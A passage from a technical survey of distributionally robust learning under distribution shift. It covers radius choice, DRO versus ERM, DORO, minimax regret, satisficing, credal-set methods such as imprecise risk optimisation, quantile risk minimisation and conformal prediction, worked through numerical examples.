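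The other model's risk falls in the move from A to B. But the chi-squared set contains the opposite change, up to a distribution with only the first kind of case, so the worst-case risk is 1. The contamination set gives the highest value for the first model and the second lowest for the other. Among the five sets around A, no shape is the least pessimistic for every loss, and a radius chosen for one shape cannot be carried over to another. The mixtures give the lowest value for both models because they contain only the change between A and B, but they require data from B.

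### The two jobs of a radius

A set's radius has to cover both the sampling error in the training data and the shift to the new domain. As with the shrinking and fixed radii discussed earlier, more data can reduce only the allowance for sampling error.

In the example with a chi-squared set around A, allowing for sampling error at the 95% level adds 0.047 to the first model's average loss with 1,000 training cases and 0.005 with 100,000. Making the set large enough to include B adds 0.51 in either case.

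The training data does not determine the size of the second allowance. If two developers have identical data from A, but one will use the model in A and the other in B, any rule that calculates a radius from the data gives them the same radius, although the first needs no allowance for shift and the second needs 0.317. Chen and colleagues likewise call the level of contamination unidentifiable from training data alone.

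Cross-validation within A does not solve the problem. It estimates risk in A, so it selects a radius that corrects for sampling error, and the best such radius usually shrinks as the data grow. Cross-validation is still useful for making that correction, but *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2021) points out that it is difficult with little data.

A developer can also derive the radius from an explicit assumption, such as the share α of the smallest group that the model must serve. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) does this for chi-squared sets, with a radius of (1/α − 1)² in the scale used here. That is large enough to cover such a group, but a distribution concentrated on a group with share α has a chi-squared divergence of only 1/α − 1 from the whole. For a group with a tenth of the cases, the formula gives 81, although a radius of 9 already includes the distributions concentrated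 on any tenth of the cases. The larger set also includes those concentrated on any 1.2%, so training has to guard against far smaller groups than the developer assumed.

### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

Robust training can also have no effect. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that, for error rates and an f-divergence set, a classifier's worst-case risk depends only on its ordinary risk. Every error has the same loss of 1, so the worst-case distribution raises the weight of all errors equally, and only their total share matters. For a chi-squared set of radius *r* and an error rate *e*, the worst-case error rate is

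e + √( r e(1 − e) )

until it reaches 1. With *r* = 0.25, an error rate of 10% becomes 25%, and one of 20% becomes 40%. The classifier with fewer errors on the training distribution always has the lower worst-case error rate too, so DRO and ERM choose the same one.

This holds as long as the worst-case error rate is below 1, which means an ordinary error rate below 1/(1 + r). Covering a pure change in prevalence from NIH to Mount Sinai required a radius of about 9.2. At this radius, every classifier with an ordinary error rate above 9.8% has a worst-case error rate of 1, so the criterion cannot distinguish between them.

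The result requires all errors to have the same loss. Suppose a missed pneumonia has a loss of 5 and a false alarm a loss of 1. One model raises a false alarm for half of all patients, so its risk is 0.5. Another misses pneumonia in 8% of patients, so its risk is 0.4. With *r* = 0.25, their worst-case risks are 0.75 and 1.08, so ERM selects the model that misses cases and DRO selects the one that raises false alarms.

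Classifiers also do not train on error rates, because these change in jumps. They use smoother losses, such as the cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues have two results for a broad family of such losses:

- If the class contains every possible classifier and the training distribution is known exactly, some DRO solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution.
- With finite data, a limited class and a single real-valued output, any point where DRO training can stop is also one where ERM can stop if it uses a steeper loss, which grows faster for badly misclassified cases.

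Hu and colleagues are right that DRO over individual cases need not give robustness in error rates. But the second result still allows DRO and ERM to give different classifiers, since a limited class of models may fit different cases when the loss is steeper. In the earlier CivilComments test, for example, chi-squared DRO had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM.

### Outliers

A steeper loss also makes a model more sensitive to outliers. Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO. Both robust methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training.

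To test whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained a model by ERM, deleted the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,049 cases, the robust methods performed well and were stable. When they then flipped 20% of the labels, ERM did only slightly worse, while the robust methods lost much of their accuracy and stability. The label-flipping result is stronger evidence, because deleting the hardest fifth of the data removes unusual but correctly labelled people along with the mistakes.

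The proposed remedy, DORO, deletes suspected outliers during training. It sorts the cases in each batch by loss, drops the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. Its guarantee requires ε to be at least the true share of outliers. That share is unknown, so the user has to choose ε.

Dropping the examples with the highest loss can remove correctly labelled cases from a neglected group, because their loss can be as high as that of mislabelled cases. In the earlier example of ten X-rays, eight images had a loss of 0.1, and two from portable scanners had a loss of 1.1. With ε = 0.1, DORO drops one portable image, and CVaR over the worst half of the remaining images falls from 0.5 to 0.32. With ε = 0.2, it drops both, leaving a loss of 0.1 on every image, and training no longer protects patients with portable scans.

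*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from data with outliers. It also criticises the theory's unusual assumptions about the losses, which can lead to weaker guarantees than those of standard robust statistics.

### Implausible worst cases

Even with clean data, the worst-case distribution may be one nobody would expect. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) point out in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* that for many common sets, this distribution puts all its weight on a few points. They cite Scarf's stock problem, where the worst distribution with a given mean and variance has only two possible values.

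In the earlier inventory example, a single product has a mean demand of 50, a standard deviation of 10, and costs of 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit of unmet demand. Scarf's solution is to order 55 units. Under the worst distribution for this order, demand is 44 with probability 73% and 66 with probability 27%, and the expected cost is 49. If demand is normally distributed, the order costs 36.8 on average, compared with 36.6 for the best order, which is 56 units.

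An implausible worst case therefore does not always lead to a poor decision. The bound of 49 is a third higher than the actual cost, but the seller gives up only about half a per cent by following Scarf's rule. Tsang and Shehadeh note that researchers have no agreed measure of conservatism, and that some use the size of the set while others use the worst-case value. In this example both would greatly overstate the loss in performance.

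### Measured costs without a shift

Two sets of experiments from 2026 give a sense of how much performance is lost to conservatism in practice: Chen and colleagues' CivilComments results and the tests on five tabular datasets in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. The table shows changes relative to ERM, in percentage points for CivilComments and in points of the score for the tabular data. The average is a reasonable stand-in for performance without a shift.

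| Data | Method | Change in average | Change in worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Group DRO with contamination | −6.3 | +49.4 |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | −12.1 | +43.4 |
| CivilComments | Chi-squared DRO | −9.3 | +22.5 |
| CivilComments | CVaR | −5.6 | +20.8 |
| Tabular | Chi-squared DRO | −2.1 | +3.1 |
| Tabular | CVaR | −3.0 | +0.9 |
| Tabular | KL | −3.1 | −1.5 |

Every robust method lowered the average, but the gains in the worst group varied widely. On CivilComments, the ERM classifier was wrong for almost every comment in its worst group, which left a lot of room for improvement. On the tabular data, the gains were small at best. The drop in the average also does not grow steadily with the size of the set. Adding contamination to group DRO enlarges its set of distributions, yet the average was 5.8 points higher than with plain group DRO.

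### Calibration on held-out domains

A developer with several training domains can set the radius by holding out one domain at a time, as in DomainBed, and choosing the radius with the lowest average or worst-case risk across the held-out domains, depending on the aim.

With ten hospitals and eight candidate radii, this method takes 80 training runs. If the criterion is the highest risk, one unusual hospital can determine the result. The method also assumes that the next shift will resemble those among the known domains. Suppose a fixed model is tested on ten hospitals that played no part in its training, and the next hospital is exchangeable with them. The probability that the next hospital has a higher risk than all ten is then 1/11, or about 9%. This figure is too optimistic if the developer used the same ten hospitals to choose the radius. A developer with only one domain cannot use the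 method.

### Sets limited to particular shifts

Hu and colleagues blame the weakness of f-divergence DRO partly on a set that lets the weight of each case change independently. They instead sort the training cases into categories, such as classes or places of collection, and allow only the categories' shares to change. For a chi-squared set with a small enough radius, the worst-case risk is then

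average risk + √r × standard deviation of the risk across categories,

where the standard deviation weights each category by its share. Suppose two classifiers both have an error rate of 10%. One is wrong for 10% of the cases in each of two equally large categories, and the other for 5% in one and 15% in the other. With *r* = 0.25 and independent weights, both have a worst-case error rate of 25%. With weights on categories, the rates are 10% and 12.5%, so the criterion favours the even classifier.

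Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets with a KL set, using the classes as categories. Training with weights on categories reduced the worst-case error rate over class shares on seven of them. On one, a census dataset for predicting income, it fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Across all eight, the change in ordinary error ranged from a fall of 0.1 points to a rise of 11 points. DRO with independent weights had a higher ordinary error rate than ERM on every dataset, and a higher worst-case error rate over class shares on five of the eight.

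A set that allows only the proportions of the categories to change gives no protection against changes within a category. If the categories are classes and the share of portable scans rises among pneumonia patients, the new distribution lies outside the set. Group DRO removes the radius by allowing every mixture of the categories, but the choice of categories is then the only assumption about how the distribution can shift.

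### Minimax regret

Some domains are harder than others for every model. If one hospital has many wrong labels, no model can have a low measured risk there, and training against the worst hospital may reduce accuracy elsewhere for little gain. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising the highest regret instead. A model's regret under a distribution is its risk minus the lowest risk any model in the class has there. DoReMi's excess loss is similar but uses a reference model in place of the best one.

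In their example, the task is to estimate a mean with squared error. In one domain every observation is 0.1. In the other, observations are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the true mean of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25. The class contains only the estimates 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Risk, constant domain | Risk, noisy domain | Highest risk | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
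| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 to save 0.03 in the noisy domain, at a cost of 0.21 in the constant one. Minimax regret chooses 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where DRO seems to make the better choice. Three models have risks of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 in one domain and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in another. (The paper writes 0.51 as 0.5 plus a small number.) DRO selects the third model, whose highest risk is 0.51. The models' highest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second model, whose risk is 0.01 lower than the third's in the first domain but 0.5 higher in the other.

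The result depends on the first model, which neither method selects. Without it, the best risk in the first domain would be 0.5 instead of 0, the third model's highest regret would fall to 0.01, and minimax regret would select the third model as well. A developer who uses regret therefore has to consider whether a model belongs in the class even if it has no chance of being chosen.

For bounded losses that do not change too sharply, Agarwal and Zhang prove that the highest regret of the trained model exceeds the lowest achievable by at most a term of order B/√n, where *B* is the largest factor by which any distribution in the set multiplies the weight of a case. For squared error and a convex class of models, this improves to B/n. A pure change in prevalence from NIH to Mount Sinai has *B* = 28.5, and offsetting it in the general bound takes about 800 times as much data. The method must also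 find the best model for each distribution, and its running time grows with the number of distributions and the square of the number of cases. Low regret does not guarantee low risk, because all the models may do badly in the new domain.

### Robust satisficing

Long and colleagues replace the radius with a target. The developer states an acceptable average loss τ, for example 5% above the lowest achievable on the training data. The method then looks for the model with the smallest *k* such that, for every distribution *Q*,

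R_Q(h) ≤ τ + k × D(Q, P̂).

The model has to meet the target on the training data, and on other distributions its risk may exceed the target only in proportion to their distance from the training data. Long and colleagues argue that a target is easier to choose than a radius because it is in the same units as the loss.

For example, three linear models have average losses of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.42 on the training data, and steepest slopes of 2, 1 and 0.5. With the Wasserstein distance and no limits on where cases can lie, *k* is the steepest slope. For a target of 0.41, satisficing selects the model with slope 1, because the flattest model's average loss is above the target. DRO would never select this model. Its worst-case risk at radius *r* is 0.40 + *r*, while the steepest model has a lower risk for radii up to 0.08 and the flattest has a lower risk for larger radii. *Globalized Adversarial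 Regret Optimization* (2026) gives further examples of satisficing solutions that are not optimal for DRO at any radius. Raising the target to 0.42 would select the flattest model and halve the slope, so a developer should try several targets.

The guarantee holds at any distance, while that of a set with a fixed radius holds only within the radius. But a developer who wants a numerical bound for a new hospital still has to know the distance to it, which is the same unknown quantity as the radius. A DRO model with a known steepest slope also has a bound of this form, equal to its average loss plus the slope times the distance.

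Long and colleagues report that satisficing gave better results on new data than robust optimisation in tests on investment portfolios and production planning. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that satisficing also generally did better in supervised learning when cross-validation set both the target and the radius. Both comparisons are weaker evidence for robustness to a new domain, because Sim co-authored both and cross-validation on the training distribution favours protection against sampling error.

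### Trade-off robust optimisation

Tsang and Shehadeh keep the set but give the worst case less weight. Their objective is

(1 − θ) × average training loss + θ × worst-case risk over the set.

This is ERM when θ = 0 and DRO when θ = 1. It equals the worst-case risk over a smaller set, whose distributions each mix the training data (weight 1 − θ) with a member of the original set (weight θ).

One of their examples is a seller who pays 2 for each unit, sells it for 30 and gets 1 back for each unsold unit. Demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 50. They use a Wasserstein set with radius 100. Moving all demand to zero takes an average distance of 50, so the set includes the possibility that nobody buys anything, which is the worst case for every order. The table shows the best orders when the reference is the true distribution rather than a sample.

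| Weight θ | Order | Expected profit | Loss if there is no demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 1,232 | 168 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 1,216 | 134 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 897 | 53 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under full DRO, the seller gives up the whole profit. With half the weight on the worst case, the seller gives up 1.3% of the profit and reduces the largest possible loss by a fifth.

The set is much too large here, and the published calculation also seems loose. For ten demand points and θ = 1, Tsang and Shehadeh report an optimal worst-case cost that differs by 2,536 from the true optimum of −1,232. This implies a cost of about 1,304, but a seller who orders nothing has a cost of 0 whatever the demand, so the optimal worst-case cost should not exceed 0. The calculation probably allowed negative demand, which their set excludes.

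Trade-off optimisation gives up the guarantee over the original set. If that set consists of the mixtures of A and B, the training data come from A, and θ = 0.5, then the objective for the model with losses 0, 1 and 4 is 0.60. This bounds the model's risk only for mixtures up to the midpoint between the domains, and its risk in B is 0.85. A higher θ also makes the set larger only if the original set contains every mixture of its members with the training data. In one of Tsang and Shehadeh's tests this condition failed, and the worst-case cost began to fall once θ passed 0.85.

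They report that values of θ between 0 and 1 can give lower costs on new data than either ERM or DRO. Training and test data came from the same distribution, so this result concerns sampling error. Their convergence theorem likewise requires θ to shrink to 0 as the amount of data grows. A developer who expects a shift has to keep θ fixed and cannot determine its value from the training data.

### The three approaches compared

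| | Distance-based DRO | Group DRO | Credal bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The test distribution lies within the chosen distance of the training distribution | The test distribution is a mixture of the known groups | The training and test distributions both belong to the credal set |
| Quantity controlled | The highest risk over the set, which training minimises | The highest group risk, which training minimises | The risk of the ERM model, through a bound in the training domain plus the diameter |
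| Price of a larger set | Usually worse average performance, and at the extreme a decision that ignores the data | Often worse average performance, with more weight on groups that have few cases | The same model with a higher bound, which is useless once it reaches 1 |
| Test distribution outside the set | No guarantee from the set alone; if the loss has a steepest slope, the bound grows by that slope times the extra Wasserstein distance | The bound grows by the largest loss times the total variation distance to the nearest mixture | The bound on the error rate grows by the total variation distance to the set |

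## Leaving the choice of robustness criterion to the user

With ERM, DRO or group DRO, the developer chooses a criterion before training and delivers one model. The user may be more or less cautious than the developer assumed, or may know more about where the model will run. The developer can instead keep the credal set and let the user choose the criterion.

### A partial order of models

Under a credal set, one model is preferred to another if its risk is no higher under every distribution in the set. Suppose the set contains all mixtures of domains A and B, and three models have these risks:

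| Model | Risk in A | Risk in B | Highest risk | Equal average | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.600 | 0.10 |
| *g* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.15 |
| *h* | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.25 |

Risk is linear in the distribution, so comparing the models in A and B is enough. Model *g* has a lower risk than *h* in both domains, which rules out *h*. But *f* is better than *g* in A and worse in B. Model *f* has the lower risk if B's share of the cases is below 60%, and *g* does if it is above 60%. The credal set does not determine which share to expect, so it leaves *f* and *g* unordered.

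The worst-case rule selects *g*, while the equal average and minimax regret both select *f*. Two users who agree on the data and the credal set can therefore still want different models.

Other rules keep every model that the set does not exclude. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) defines three of them, which in terms of risk are:

- Interval dominance drops a model if its lowest risk is above another model's highest risk.
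- Maximality drops a model if some other model has a lower risk under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility keeps a model only if it is the best one under at least one distribution in the set.

Interval dominance drops the fewest models and needs only each model's lowest and highest risk. Here it keeps all three, because the lowest risk of *h* (0.60) is below the highest risk of *g* (0.75). Maximality and E-admissibility keep only *f* and *g*.

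Maximality and E-admissibility would give different results for a fourth model with risks of 0.45 in A and 0.81 in B. Neither *f* nor *g* beats it in both domains, so maximality keeps it. But for every mixture, either *f* or *g* has a lower risk, so E-admissibility drops it. Picking *f* with probability 40% and *g* otherwise gives expected risks of 0.44 in A and 0.79 in B, both lower than the fourth model's. If the fourth model's risks were instead 0.42 and 0.78, it would be the best choice when B's share is 60%, even though it would not be the best in A or in B. A user who applies E-admissibility therefore has to check the mixtures as well as the extreme points.

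### One model for every level of caution

Singh and colleagues bring this idea into training and call it imprecise domain generalisation. In their example, an engineer trains a model for medical software on data from European hospitals, and doctors may use the software outside Europe. The engineer and the doctors work for different institutions, so the engineer may have to guess how cautious the doctors want to be. Singh and colleagues instead let the operator, here the doctor, state a preference λ between 0 and 1 when using the model.

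The user's preference λ sets the level of a CVaR over domains rather than individual cases. The criterion is the average risk in the worst fraction 1 − λ of the training domains, so λ = 0 gives the average over all domains and λ = 1 gives the highest domain risk. In the example with A and B, *f* is better for λ below 1/6 and *g* is better for λ above it. With *d* domains, every λ from 1 − 1/*d* upwards gives the worst case, so changing λ within that range has no effect, and the range is large when there are few domains.

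Operators could also set the weight of each domain directly. Singh and colleagues reject this because the weights are hard to interpret and an operator might favour the easy domains. CVaR never gives a low-risk domain more weight than a high-risk one, but this also excludes some reasonable preferences. A doctor who knows that 80% of the patients will resemble those in A cannot express this through λ, because B always gets at least half the weight when *f* and *g* are compared.

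The trained model takes λ as an input alongside the patient's data, so the operator can change λ without retraining. In a small model, a second network can compute the model's parameters from λ. In a larger one, additional layers rescale and shift the internal features by amounts that depend on λ.

### The training algorithm

If the network could represent a separate model for every λ, the criteria would not conflict. In practice all values of λ share parameters, so a training step that helps one may harm another. The developer could draw λ uniformly during training and minimise the average criterion, but Singh and colleagues object that a uniform distribution expresses a definite belief, not ignorance. Their algorithm, imprecise risk optimisation (IRO), looks for steps that harm no value of λ:

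1. The program draws several values of λ from a distribution *Q*, which starts out uniform.
2. For each value, it computes the model's risk in every training domain, combines these risks into the CVaR for that λ, and finds the gradient.
3. It adjusts *Q* to make the average gradient as short as possible.
4. It draws new values of λ from the adjusted *Q* and moves the parameters a small step against their average gradient.
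5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 until the average gradient is close to zero.

For example, suppose λ has only two values, and their criteria have gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). The equal average of the gradients is (1.5, 1), and a small step against it lowers the first criterion but raises the second. The shortest weighted average is (0, 1), with weights 0.2 and 0.8, and a small step against it lowers both. When the shortest weighted average is zero, no small step can improve every criterion. Many points can meet this condition, so the compromise that training reaches still depends on where it starts.

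Singh and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind raises none of the criteria. Their proof requires the search to cover all distributions over λ, including mixtures. The program searches only the Beta distributions, a two-parameter family that does not contain most of its mixtures, and it estimates the gradients from samples. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the program's steps.

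### What the theory says about the operator's risk

A second result concerns an operator whose λ the developer never learns. With *n* cases per domain and *m* sampled values of λ, it bounds the gap between the model's criterion at this λ and the best achievable value. The bound is of order

1/√n + 1/√m,

and it is looser if *Q* rarely produces values near the operator's λ.

The result assumes that the criterion is linear in the domain risks. A weighted average with fixed weights is linear, but CVaR is not. For example, risks of (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have a worst case of 1, and their sum, (1, 1), also has a worst case of 1, whereas linearity would require 2. This problem is easy to fix, because errors in the estimated domain risks change CVaR by at most the largest error.

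The other problem is that a very flexible model could be optimal at all *m* sampled values of λ and useless between them. The proof does not account for this because it assumes the trained model is independent of the sampled values. A valid bound would need a limit on how quickly the model can change with λ. The program draws new values at every step, which makes this failure less likely in practice.

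### Experiments with a stated preference

Singh and colleagues measure the highest regret over all λ, where regret is the amount by which the model's criterion exceeds that of a model trained for that λ alone. In a simulation with 250 training and 250 test domains, the output was roughly equal to the input in about half the domains and to its negative in the rest. The highest regret was 0.87 for IRO, 2.01 for worst-case training and 6.18 for average-case training. IRO's large advantage is expected, because the other two models cannot adjust to λ. A fairer baseline also takes λ as an input but is trained on uniformly drawn values of it. In a separate comparison, this baseline's highest regret was 0.94, against 0.56 for IRO.

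They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals, with the four seasons of one year as training domains and those of the next year as test domains. The highest regret was 0.42 for IRO, 0.66 for worst-case training, 0.72 for uniform sampling and 4.81 for average-case training. The standard errors were 0.08 for IRO and 0.13 for uniform sampling, so there is moderate evidence that IRO is better than uniform sampling. At high λ, IRO beat models trained only for that λ. Singh and colleagues explain that CVaR discards data from low-risk domains, while a shared model can still learn from it.

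The third test used a version of Colored MNIST with ten training domains. The share of red digits that belong to the positive class, *e*, was below 0.15 in seven domains and 0.58, 0.70 and 0.99 in the other three. A classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy in every domain. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and, calculated from it, the largest gap to the best possible accuracy. The last row, which is not from the paper, combines two of the published baselines.

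| Method | *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 | 45.9 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 31.5 |
| Uniform sampling of λ | 96.0 | 63.1 | 68.3 | 31.7 |
| IRO | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 29.7 |
| ERM for *e* = 0, group DRO otherwise | 96.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 | 24.5 |

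IRO's results assume that the operator sets λ to 0 for *e* = 0 and close to 1 for the other two domains, so the operator must know which kind of domain the model will be used on. The model trained with uniform sampling also takes λ as an input, but ERM, group DRO and V-REx do not. An operator with this knowledge could also switch between an ERM model and a group DRO model. The largest gap for this pair is smaller than IRO's, although IRO is more accurate at *e* = 0.5. The test shows that one network can replace several models, but not that it does better than a well-chosen pair.

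Choosing λ also cannot protect against domains that are not mixtures of the training domains. In the standard version of Colored MNIST, where colour is reliable in both training domains and misleading in the test domain, IRO classified 28.4% of test images correctly and ERM 27.9%. Adding V-REx's variance penalty, multiplied by λ, raised IRO's accuracy to 71.4%. V-REx alone reached 71.6% after initial training with ERM, but only 55.2% without it.

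### The burden on developer and operator

A partial order can leave an operator with many models and no reason to prefer one. The parameter λ resolves this only if the operator can choose a value for it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that operators may find it hard to state their aversion to risk, and that it is unclear which λ suits a new domain. A doctor might find it easier to choose from a table showing each hospital's error rate at a few values of λ.

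Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study a similar problem, in which a forecaster reports a set of probabilities, for example that the chance of rain is between 60 and 80%. A scoring rule should give the forecaster the best expected score for reporting this range truthfully. But one report may score better than another under some probabilities in the range and worse under others, so the forecaster faces the same indecision as a user comparing *f* and *g*. Singh et al. show that truthful reporting is possible if the decision-maker tells the forecaster how the range will be used, for instance by averaging or by taking the worst case. To prevent the forecaster from tailoring the report to one known rule, the decision-maker reveals only a probability distribution over rules.

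Training for all values of λ also takes more computation than training for one. The additional computation in an IRO step grows in proportion to the number of sampled values, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples. The network also needs enough capacity to behave differently at each λ.

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* avoids this problem by training only for the two ends of the range of risks, using a pessimistic and an optimistic output layer that share the rest of the network. If an annotator states only that an image has at least a 70% probability of showing a cat, the pessimistic layer trains on whichever label distribution fits this statement and gives the highest loss, and the optimistic layer on the one that gives the lowest. The distance between their predictions indicates how much the vague labels matter for a given image, and users who need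 one prediction get the average. The method assumes a fixed input distribution, so it does not address changes in the images after a move to a new hospital.

### Quantiles over a population of domains

Another approach avoids both the worst case and an open choice by assuming that domains are random draws from a population. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, look for the model with the smallest *t* such that

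P( risk in a random domain ≤ t ) ≥ p.

With *p* = 0.9, the model's risk is at most *t* in at least 90% of domains, where *t* is the *p*-quantile of the domain risks (value at risk applied to domains). This quantile does not measure how high the risk is in the remaining domains. Suppose one model has a risk of 0.1 in 91 hospitals and 0.9 in nine, while another has a risk of 0.2 in all 100. The first model has the lower 90% quantile (0.1 against 0.2), but its average risk in its worst ten hospitals is 0.82, against 0.2 for the second.

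In training, the program computes the risk in each known domain, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these risks and minimises the curve's *p*-quantile. The smoothing allows for risks higher than any observed. If the curve is normal, the quantile is the average risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation (1.28 for *p* = 0.9). As *p* approaches 1, the multiple grows without limit, so training favours models with equal risks in all domains, as V-REx does with a large penalty.

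Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as both the number of domains and the number of cases in each grow. More cases per domain make the estimate of each domain's risk more precise, but only more domains make the level *p* reliable. For a single fixed model and 100 hospitals, there is a 95% probability that the observed share of hospitals below any given risk is within 14 percentage points of the true share. The true level could therefore be 76% when the nominal level is 90%, and the margin of error is larger for a model trained on the same hospitals.

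One of their tests used wildlife photographs from 243 cameras for training and from 48 other cameras for testing, with each camera as a domain. The table summarises the risks across the test cameras.

| Method | Mean | 90% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, *p* = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, *p* = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
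| Quantile, *p* = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% quantile gave the lowest 90% quantile, and *p* = 0.99 gave the lowest maximum. The lower means are more surprising, since ERM directly optimizes average performance. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the test cameras may be harder than the training cameras. If the test cameras are harder, the assumption that cameras are drawn at random from one population does not hold in this test.

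A second test, on molecules, had more than 40,000 test domains with fewer than four molecules each on average. Compared with ERM, training at *p* = 0.99 cut the highest risk from 16.0 to 7.2 and raised the mean only from 0.051 to 0.053. But with so few molecules per domain, a single molecule can determine the highest risk. The published quantiles for group DRO and IRM on this dataset are identical to those for the camera dataset, apparently by mistake, so they can't be used for comparison.

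### Whether domains have a probability distribution

Singh and colleagues cite Walley's argument against replacing a credal set with a second-order probability, which is a distribution over distributions. Someone who gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and acts on expected loss, behaves exactly like someone who is certain of the mixture 0.6A + 0.4B. The credal set is reduced to a single distribution, and the person prefers *f* to *g* (an expected loss of 0.55 against 0.60) without learning anything about the new domain. Singh and colleagues conclude that assuming a distribution over domains is equivalent to the i.i.d. assumption.

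This conclusion holds for expected loss on one random case, but not for quantiles. Suppose every hospital in one country has an equal mixture of A's and B's patients, while in a second country, half the hospitals are like A and half are like B. A random patient has the same distribution in both countries. But the 90% quantile of the hospital risks is 0.60 for *f* and 0.625 for *g* in the first country, and 0.85 for *f* and 0.75 for *g* in the second. Quantile risk minimisation therefore selects *f* in the first country and *g* in the second.

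The probabilities can also be frequencies rather than beliefs. Eastwood and colleagues propose selecting 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and using the model in all US hospitals. The random selection justifies the second-order distribution, which can be estimated from the hospitals' data. Eastwood and colleagues concede that real domains are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals may open. A developer with data from three hospitals that happened to be available has no such justification, and a credal set requires weaker assumptions.

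### When evidence widens the range

An observation can also make users who keep a credal set less certain. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose that half the patients in each of two hospitals have pneumonia, and that technicians place a metal marker on the left of half the X-rays and on the right of the others. In one hospital, 90% of patients with a left marker have pneumonia, compared with 10% of those with a right marker. In the other hospital, these percentages are reversed. The credal set for a new hospital contains all mixtures of the two.

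Before anyone looks at the marker, the probability of pneumonia is 50% under every distribution in the set. Once the marker is seen, whether it is on the left or the right, the probability ranges from 10 to 90% across the set. This could not happen with a single distribution, because the probability before the observation is an average of the possible probabilities after it.

Dilation can lead a cautious user to a worse decision. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and referring the patient to a specialist has a loss of 0.6. Without the marker, diagnosing pneumonia has an expected loss of 0.5 in every hospital in the set, so the user chooses it over referral. Once the user sees the marker, whatever its result, any diagnosis has a worst-case expected loss of 0.9. The user therefore refers every patient, at a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

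DRO avoids this outcome because it evaluates a complete decision rule before anyone sees a patient. One of its options is the rule that ignores the marker, which has a worst-case risk of 0.5. The problem arises when a user updates the credal set for each patient and then applies the worst-case rule again. The wide range still correctly describes what the user knows about a patient with a left marker. Labelled cases from the new hospital would narrow it by showing how the marker and the disease are related there.

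## Predictions that are sets: coverage and size under shift

A doctor who faces a wide range of probabilities can refer the patient to a specialist. Similarly, a model can output a set of every label that remains plausible, such as "pneumonia or oedema". A model that always outputs every possible label has 100% coverage, because the set always contains the true label, but it gives the doctor no useful information. The size of the sets therefore matters as well as their coverage.

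### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. It turns the output of any trained model into sets with a chosen coverage, 1 − α. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. The developer trains a model on one part of the data and keeps *n* other labelled cases for calibration.
2. The developer chooses a score s(x, y) that is high when the label *y* fits the input *x* badly. One choice is 1 minus the model's probability for *y*.
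3. The program computes the score of the true label for every calibration case and sorts the results.
4. It takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. For a new input, it names every label whose score is at most the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.75, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.25. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.30 for oedema and 0.10 for neither gets the set "pneumonia or oedema". If pneumonia has a probability of 0.92, it is the only label in the set.

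The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 lowest with 90% probability. Ties can only raise the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are then larger. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the position in step 4 is higher than *n*, so the set has to contain every label.

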